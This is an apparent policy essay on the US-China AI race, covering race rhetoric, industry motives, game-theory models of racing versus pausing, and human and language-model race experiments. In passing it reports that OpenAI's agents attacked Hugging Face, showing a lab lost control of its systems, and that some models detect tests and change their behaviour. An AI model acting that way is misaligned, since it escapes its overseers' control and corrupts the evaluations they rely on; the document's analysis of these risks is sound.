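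The disagreement is mostly about how likely loss of control is. If Tegmark is right, loss of control is close to certain whoever wins, so there is nothing to gain by winning. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and greatly fears Chinese domination can reasonably disagree. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that a leading company can temporarily lose control of its systems, but not that this would happen with every system. Experts are divided too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which 40% thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043.

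### No finish line

Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A country that gained a lead would have to keep defending it. It could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They think politicians who promise to win should say whether they mean one of these.

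They also argue that going faster helps the other side catch up, because knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the idea worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. A lead may not bring lasting profits either, because people can switch AI models more easily than they can leave a social network that all their friends use.

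Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, which depend on factories and practical skills that nobody can copy from a published paper. AI seems to fall between these technologies and ones that are easy to copy, because ideas spread quickly but computing power does not. That would explain why Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones since 2023 without catching up.

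AI that speeds up AI research is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson's argument. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader. They also think rivals would soon catch up once the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves. But even a short lead could become very valuable. If AI made research ten times as fast, a country six months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace.

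A small lead can also matter without any such acceleration, and it matters most when a country can use it to do something that its rival cannot undo. Graylin concludes that leads in software are temporary, because the publicly available GPT-5.5 soon performed as well as Anthropic's Mythos on new cybersecurity tests. He is probably right, but Mythos was ahead for long enough to help the makers of Firefox fix many security bugs. An attacker with the same head start could have used those bugs to break in before they were fixed.

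Armed forces may be slower to benefit. Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its secret networks, and that it reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. If so, a lab's six-month lead may disappear before a soldier can use the model. Anthropic has claimed that a government could start using a new capability within weeks, which seems more plausible for a small hacking unit than for an army.

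### What China is trying to win

People who agree that there is a race still disagree about what countries are competing for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between a race for military supremacy and one for economic supremacy, which is more like securing oil than building nuclear weapons. It makes sense to keep chips and models away from rivals, and from other countries that might pass them on, if the race is military, but to sell as many as possible if it is economic.

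The Biden and Trump administrations have defined winning differently. The Biden administration feared that China would reach AGI first and restricted chip sales. Under President Trump, David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and argued that Chinese AI systems should run on American chips. A chip sale to China could therefore count as a defeat under one administration and a victory under the next.

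China's official plans are mostly about using AI widely. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The strategy focuses on bringing AI into different industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the current five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and its top planning agency compares AI with the steam engine and electricity. The government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single project, which a serious state attempt to build AGI would probably require.

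Figures on AI use in China fit this account. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, according to Graylin, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

Some Chinese companies want more than this. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they hope to build AGI. At Alibaba's cloud computing conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He said AI would first learn from people, then help them by acting on its own, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would add to this.

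Transformer argues that such ambitions have little funding compared with American ones. It contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison looks less convincing now that DeepSeek has raised more than $7 billion in a single round. Alibaba's spending is also substantial, though much of it pays for data centres that run customers' ordinary applications. Wu's company sells cloud computing, so he, like the heads of American companies, has a commercial reason to predict a future that needs a lot of it.

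Several leading Chinese companies want to build AGI or superintelligence, while the government's published priorities lie elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". But governments can change their intentions much faster than their capabilities. Stalin gave the atomic bomb fairly low priority until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Two weeks later he put a committee with sweeping powers in charge of the project, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

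Beijing could change its mind just as quickly and redirect its companies. But an order would not give those companies more advanced chips, so the United States would probably have some warning before China caught up. Stalin's decision also supports the worry in the October 2026 paper, because an American success changed his priorities.

American talk of a race could have a similar effect. Arbel and Tokson call it a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

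Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI plan in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. One remark is weak evidence, but it shows how Americans' belief that China is already racing could be part of what leads China to start.

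### Who gains from the story

Having a rival makes it easier for AI companies to ask for money and oppose regulation. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others. Transformer's investigation, which draws on an academic paper, documents how companies have used the idea.

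In 2017, China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the US Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

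Companies used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the industry.

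The New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, reported that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner has profited from the race. Soon after calling for trillion-dollar spending on data centres and power in an essay, he started an investment fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

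Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants tighter limits on chip sales. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company says the policy that suits its business would also beat China. This suggests that commercial interests influence what companies conclude from the rivalry, but it doesn't show that the companies invented the rivalry or don't believe in it.

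Lobbying and contracts are weak evidence of motive. A company that sincerely feared China would also offer to help the Pentagon, and Aschenbrenner may have invested in data centres because he believed his own forecast. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

Industry lobbying also can't easily explain the chip controls of October 2022, which cost Nvidia sales. Some of the officials behind them came from think tanks and research groups that worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The foundation Open Philanthropy has supported both sides of the argument, since it funded two of the think tanks involved and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

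Some of the criticism also comes from a small group of people. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor both helped write the academic paper behind the investigation. Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh when they argue that Americans created the story of a race to superintelligence. The investigation and Rendall and colleagues' argument are therefore better counted as one line of research than as two independent confirmations.

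A claim can be both self-serving and true, so the motives behind it are a reason to look for independent evidence but can't replace that evidence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force and Senator John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force wanted more missiles and Kennedy wanted to be president. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had very few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. If the photographs had shown hundreds of them, the Air Force would have been right, even though its motives were the same.

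### What would tell the claims apart

The claim that nobody can win depends mainly on whether developers get better at controlling their systems. A good measure of this is how often each new generation of models breaks its rules in tests designed by outsiders. Counting incidents would be misleading, because people use AI more every year. If the rate of rule-breaking fell over several generations while the models became more capable, Tegmark's premise would look weaker. But some models can already detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so good results would count for less if testers could not rule this out.

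Researchers could test whether AI has a finish line by measuring how long rivals take to match each important advance. DeepSeek took four months to match o1. Arbel and Tokson are probably right about how long leads last if the gap on private tests stays below a year even though American companies spend several times as much, but probably wrong if AI systems take over most research and the gap grows to two years.

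How China uses its scarce chips would reveal more about its aims than speeches do. An order to pool them for one enormous training run would suggest that Beijing had decided to race. Secrecy around leading researchers would suggest the same. It would also be a sign if several Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models' weights, though a company might do that just to earn more. If most of the chips continue to run chatbots, factories and cheap services for export, wide adoption is probably still the main goal.

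A company's sincerity is easiest to judge when acting on its argument would cost it money. Nvidia argues for selling chips to China, which would increase its sales, so the argument is weak evidence of what the company believes. Amodei's call for American developers to slow down is some evidence that he means it, because a slowdown could reduce Anthropic's income. Anthropic slowing down while its competitors did not would be stronger evidence.

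## Whether a country can gain by stopping: models and experiments

People who reject a pause usually argue that a country that stops will lose the race. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this is a good reason to keep racing. In the models researchers have built so far, that depends mainly on how much worse a country thinks losing control of AI would be than losing the race. If it would be only a little worse, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If it would be much worse, each does better by stopping as long as it expects the other to stop too. If a country fears losing control even more than that, it does better by stopping even if its rival carries on.

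### Two games

Most arguments about the race follow the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, a 1950s thought experiment from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) retells a version in which the police have captured two partners in crime. Each can betray the other in the hope of going free, or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

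In the AI version, each country chooses to stop or race. The numbers below rank the results for our side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the rival ranks its own results the same way.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 3 | 1 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

The popular case for racing is that we would like to stop, but somebody else would build the technology anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, a country might get 4 by racing and 3 by stopping if its rival stops, and 2 by racing and 1 by stopping if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, though both could have had 3 by stopping.

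The main alternative is the trust game, also called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare catches nothing.

| Trust game | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 4 | 1 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

The games differ only in the two numbers under "Rival stops", which have swapped places. Which game we see therefore depends on whether we think racing alone would be better for us than both sides stopping. Someone who expects a lone racer to win safely will think it would be, and will see a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks even a lone racer would probably lose control of what it built will prefer that both sides stop. Katzke and Futerman take this second view of superintelligence and call the race a trust dilemma.

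In the trust game, a country will stop if it has good evidence that its rival has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma that the countries play only once, the same evidence does not reduce the temptation to race, so an agreement would also need penalties.

### How competition wears away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster.

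A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are at full enmity, μ is 1.5, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start at complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by two-thirds of a point. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk if that team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is half a point. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams make the cut, and they keep cutting until safety has fallen to 75%. At that level, a further cut would still add two-thirds of a point to the chance of winning, but a win is worth only 75% as much as at the start, so the gain is half a point, equal to the loss. Each team still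 has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 25%.

In general, when nobody knows anybody's capability, teams settle on a safety level of μ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams (or on complete safety, if that figure is above 1). More teams and more enmity both lower it. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, but they give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.5:

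| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Surprisingly, the average danger in the model is higher when teams know each other's capabilities than when each team knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if that capability is low. When all capabilities are known, the leading team can work out how much safety it can maintain without letting the second team overtake it. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.6 allows 60% safety and a lead of 0.05 allows only 5%. Close races are common enough in the model to raise the average danger.

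There are exceptions. At half enmity, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be a weak one that gambled. With μ at 5 and half enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

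In this model, a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more care, so governments still have reason to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI. The Allied scientists who overestimated the German bomb programme would have had less reason to hurry if they had known more about it. Measurement is risky in the model when it reveals a close race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing the enmity between rivals directly, by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

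Their model is also limited by its assumption that teams at full enmity consider any disaster only as bad as a rival's victory. Many people who fear AI think human extinction would be far worse than coming second, even to an enemy.

### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit. Theirs is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine what they gain or lose:

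- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of loss of control (C) is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both countries bear it, whoever caused it.
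- Uncertainty (σ) determines how far a lead or a burst of speed improves a country's chance of winning.

In the model, a country that pauses has no chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance. Racing helps a country as much as a 0.15 improvement in its position would. If both countries race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level and approaches 1 as the gap Δ grows.

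Suppose the two countries are exactly level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.50. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%. With C at 5, racing alone is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08. The same method gives the rest of this table, which shows the value to one country of each combination of choices:

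| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race alone | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| We pause alone | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone beats a joint pause and racing together beats pausing alone. When C is 5, the countries are in a trust game, because racing alone is much worse than a joint pause, but pausing alone is still the worst result. When C is 10, a country does slightly better by pausing even if its rival races. The first change happens when C is about 1.6, and the second when C is about 8.9.

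On this scale a rival's safe victory is worth 0, so a C of 5 means that a catastrophe would be five times as far below a rival's victory as one's own victory would be above it. People who think that Chinese (or American) domination would be nearly as bad as losing control of AI have a C close to zero and should race, while those who think extinction would be ten times worse than domination should stop, even if the rival does not.

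In the trust game, when C is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 79% likely to pause. When C is 5, a 20% chance is enough. Greater fear of losing control therefore makes agreement easier, even when that fear is well below the level at which either country would stop alone.

When one country is ahead, the two no longer face the same choice. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

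- Both race, because neither fears a catastrophe enough to give up its chance of winning. This is most likely when the countries are nearly level.
- Both pause, because both fear a catastrophe more than they value winning.
- They are in a trust game, where both racing and both pausing are stable, and what happens depends on what each expects of the other.
- Only the leader pauses. It will probably win anyway and does not want the extra danger, while the country behind sees racing as its best chance.

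The last case matters most to a country deciding whether to stop first. Suppose the gap is 0.2, somewhat more than the boost from racing, and C is 2. If both countries race, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and a result worth 0.45. If the leader pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls to 62%, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. The result is then worth 0.51, so the leader gains by stopping even though its rival keeps racing.

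It is hard to say whether the American lead is large enough for this, because nobody has measured how much time a competitor would save by neglecting safety. If the lead is six to eight months, the United States could do thorough safety work and stay ahead if that work takes three months, but not if it takes two years. Amodei reasons similarly when he proposes that democracies slow down by no more than their lead.

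Restraint also becomes more attractive when winning is worth less. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, the two turning points for level countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Offers to share the benefits of AI could therefore encourage restraint, if the other side believes them.

Raising uncertainty (σ) to 0.2 lowers the turning points to 0.8 and 2.2. It makes racing less effective, since a lone racer's chance of winning falls from 82% to 68%. Roussel and colleagues attribute the lower turning points to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one country always builds it. The safer conclusion is that countries race less when cutting corners gains them less.

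For the same reason, a pause in this model is different from a moratorium. Even if both countries pause, one of them goes on to win with a completely safe superintelligence. A joint pause is worth 0.50 to each only because each still has an even chance of winning. If stopping meant that nobody got superintelligence for decades, both countries would give up its benefits, and a joint stop could be worth less than 0.50. It could also be worth more to a country that mainly wants to avoid losing.

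The 15% risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were estimating the dangers of advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. A higher figure would not simply strengthen the case for stopping, because the model ties danger to speed, and a 30% risk comes with twice the boost. Level countries could then pause together once C passed 0.6, but neither would pause alone until C passed 21.

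Roussel and colleagues believe that governments and the public increasingly fear loss of control. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments began founding in late 2023. Most of this is more than two years old, and President Trump revoked one of the measures they cite, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. C also measures how a country's leaders would weigh a catastrophe against defeat, while polls and signatures show how many people worry. There is little direct evidence of how leaders in either Washington or Beijing would weigh the two.

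### What each side believes about the other

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and the other still gains something by adopting it. Neither can choose to stop, so the model examines whether the United States and China could both go more slowly, a less demanding step than a moratorium.

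Countries tend to accelerate when they think the advantage of being first is larger than the risks of hurrying. If they think the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This matches the other model as C rises. Abraham and colleagues stress that these are perceived costs and benefits, so a country can enter or leave the dilemma by changing its mind, even if the technology stays the same.

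They also study a version in which the countries choose repeatedly, earn something from partial progress and have beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In a repeated game, a country that breaks a bargain today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. If both expect AGI in ten years, each has time to respond when the other speeds up, and the prospect of that response can keep both slow. If either expects AGI next spring, that prospect does little to deter it. Warnings that dangerous AI is only months away can therefore both help and hurt cooperation, by making leaders more afraid of losing control and by persuading them that there is no time for a bargain.

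Roussel and colleagues expect something similar if their game ran over many rounds. They expect that a country would pause until it gained less from further safety work than from moving before its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a later RAND model that adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. In this model, those dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

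Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have an incentive to hurry until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that both sides know the risks, each knows that the other knows them, and each knows that the other knows this.

Their model assumes that both countries see the payoffs in the same way. The earlier table shows why this matters. If one country has a C of 5 and its rival has a C of 1, the rival will race whatever the first country does. Racing together is worth −0.33 to the more fearful country and pausing alone −0.43, so it races too. One country that takes the danger lightly is therefore enough to keep both racing. Suspecting that the rival takes it lightly has the same effect, and neither government can check what the other believes. None of these models includes inspectors, satellites or any other way for one country to verify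 what the other is doing.

The models also treat each country as one person with one set of preferences. In September 2026 Amodei asked American developers to slow down and President Trump rejected the idea, so it is unclear whose C the models should use for the United States. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party trying to keep the presidency plays its own game on a four-year schedule, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. Companies also race against others in their own country, so even if two governments agreed to pause, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could keep competing as hard as before unless each government could control its own developers.

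### When each side thinks it is the careful one

In the models so far, racing is equally dangerous whichever country does it. But many people on both sides believe their own country would take more care, and this belief can turn a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

When C is 5, each country wants to pause if the other will. That changes if each believes that its own engineers would run a 5% risk of catastrophe when racing and the rival's engineers a 25% risk. Racing alone then looks worth 0.82 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 5), or 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 from a joint pause. Racing also looks better than pausing if the rival races. Both countries therefore race, and if the true risk is 15% for each, each country's expected payoff is −0.33.

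The two countries disagree only about which of them is the careful one. Each has an even chance of winning, so both estimate the average risk of a race at 15%, the same as before.

A country's confidence in itself and its distrust of its rival have separate effects. Suppose a country accepts that its own racing carries a 15% risk but thinks its rival's carries 25%. Racing alone is still worth only 0.08, so it still prefers a joint pause. The two can still make a bargain, but the country will now pause only if the chance that its rival will pause is above 39%, instead of 20%. It stops wanting a bargain only when it thinks its own risk is below about 6.5%.

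If this is right, evidence that a country can lose control of its own AI may do more to bring about an agreement than evidence that its rival is trustworthy. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave Americans evidence of the first kind.

### People in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can gain by taking risks. They recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. These participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Most of the other 133 dropped out because they ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

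The participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more immediately (2 or 2.4 units, against 0.6 or 1 for Safe). After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

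Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected that people who faced a maximum of 90% would play more safely than people who faced 60%, and that general willingness to take risks would be related to how often people chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Their willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

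The rules help to explain why a high maximum had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum is 90% and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once takes a 10% chance of a setback but wins outright, earning about 99 units on average. Each player therefore does better by being slightly less careful than the opponent, and if both reason this way, both become less careful. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut their safety for much the same reason.

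After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In one of their simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The method they had registered in advance gave a weaker result, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

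The effect of falling behind, which gave the study its title, is less certain. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, those further behind chose Unsafe more often. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. The data give stronger support to the idea that people match a reckless opponent than to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

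In this experiment only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas if a country lost control of its AI, everyone could suffer, including countries that had behaved well. A player who chose Safe therefore risked only losing to a reckless opponent, so the game is a poor test of whether people would stop a race that threatened them all. The sums of money were small, the race took a few minutes, and the players could not talk to each other or make promises. The Future of Life Institute helped to fund the work.

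### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) followed up with AI models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the two-player race, each providing 60 sequences of choices.

Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Each model's play also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted all the games into 11 typical patterns. Human games covered all 11, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two patterns, both of which began with both sides playing Safe.

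Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85% of the time in any position.

How the researchers described a player mattered much more. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented a cautious executive and others a bold one. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

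It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It remembered the rules 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22%. A government that used a language model to predict how a rival would respond to a pause could therefore get opposite answers from two models, or from the same model after changing one sentence of the instructions.

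## The view that costs will make governments the funders

The models of the race all assume that both countries can afford to keep going. Some people doubt that private investors can pay for much longer. They expect frontier AI to reach a funding threshold, the point at which an AI model costs more than investors will pay and only a government or group of governments could fund it. Legislatures would then decide how long the race went on, as they decide how long to fund aircraft carriers and space programmes.

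### Where the claim comes from

Amodei made some of the best-known early forecasts of cost, but he expected commercial demand to drive the spending. In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that spending on the largest models would rise about 100-fold because people saw "a huge amount of economic value" in AI. He said the economy would do this if left to itself, whether or not it was a good thing.

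Ezra Klein of The New York Times interviewed Amodei in April 2024, and a blog reposted the interview as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. Amodei said that current models cost about $100 million to train, that the next ones would cost closer to $1 billion, and that the models of 2025 and 2026 would cost $5–10 billion. Klein wondered whether $100 billion would come next. Amodei agreed that anyone who wanted to build the largest models would have to be a large company, partner with one, or get the money from a government.

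Klein also asked whether the US government should build its own models to understand what it was regulating. Amodei thought some governments would, but he pointed out that an agency with $100 billion to spend would still have to hire people under government rules. He was more confident that governments should use and adapt models that companies had built. Since then, OpenAI has raised $122 billion from private investors in a single round, though that money pays for everything the company does, not just one model.

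Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast much higher costs, with computing clusters reaching hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and over $1 trillion by 2030 (cited in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to take charge of the work, but mainly to protect it from China rather than because companies would run out of money.

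Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, came closer to the claim, writing in Fortune that if the trend continued, training would eventually cost too much for any company relative to how much each new model improved. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, had warned that the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than annual US GDP by the mid-2030s. A government couldn't pay that much either, and Heim's point was that the growth has to slow down no matter who is paying.

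The firmest statements come from people who want a public project. Two researchers argued in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* that the best AI chips were "too expensive for any individual European company or country to afford". Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote around the time of the 2024 American election that only economies worth several trillion dollars could pay for the research centre he proposed. Ben Buchanan and Collins, two former White House officials, argue in Foreign Affairs that America's reliance on private companies to scale up AI is reaching its limits, and that earlier breakthrough technologies depended much more on public money. GIS Reports' *The trillion-dollar question for AI business models* (2026) argues that AI companies' running costs exceed their revenue and that their infrastructure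 needs require state involvement. But a company can lose money for years if investors keep funding it, so losses alone don't show that it has reached the point of needing government money.

### Who could pay

Parker, Miller and Levaunt's *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (2025), written for RAND, groups possible futures by who pays to train the models, to help governments and companies judge when each way of funding makes sense. They describe two camps. One believes that AI could bring enormous gains, with a large advantage for whoever is first, if governments coordinate national and global resources to support huge investments. The other believes that the private sector may be able to raise the money itself.

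The possible payers want different things in return, and would stop for different reasons:

| Payer | What it wants | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| A large company | More profit, or protection for the profits it has | Its other businesses earn less, or AI adds too little |
| Outside investors and lenders | A better return than they could get elsewhere | They lose confidence in future revenue |
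| Philanthropists | Progress on a cause | The sums become too large |
| One government | Security, growth or knowledge for its own country | Voters prefer other spending |
| Several governments together | The same, plus a share of the control | A member leaves |

Philanthropists no longer compete to build the largest models. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, they once gave AI research hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through universities, but companies and venture capitalists now spend billions. Donors now fund safeguards and research that companies neglect. Governments could do the same if they decided frontier models were too expensive.

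### The economic argument

The case for a public payer has four steps:

1. The cost of a frontier model multiplies each year. Epoch AI's director told Meyer in 2024 that training costs were roughly tripling annually. At that rate, a $1 billion model would become an $81 billion model in four years.
2. Private investors will pay only if the developer can collect enough from its customers to repay them with a profit.
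3. Some of the benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing.
4. The cost can therefore grow larger than anything the developer could earn but remain smaller than the benefit to everyone. Only a government, which can tax everyone who benefits, would then pay.

Suppose customers would pay $40 billion, after running costs, to use a model over its lifetime, and other people would gain another $60 billion. Private investors might fund the model if it cost $30 billion to build, but not if it cost $70 billion. A government that counted everyone's gains could justify spending $70 billion, but nobody should build the model for $120 billion, because that exceeds the total gain of $100 billion.

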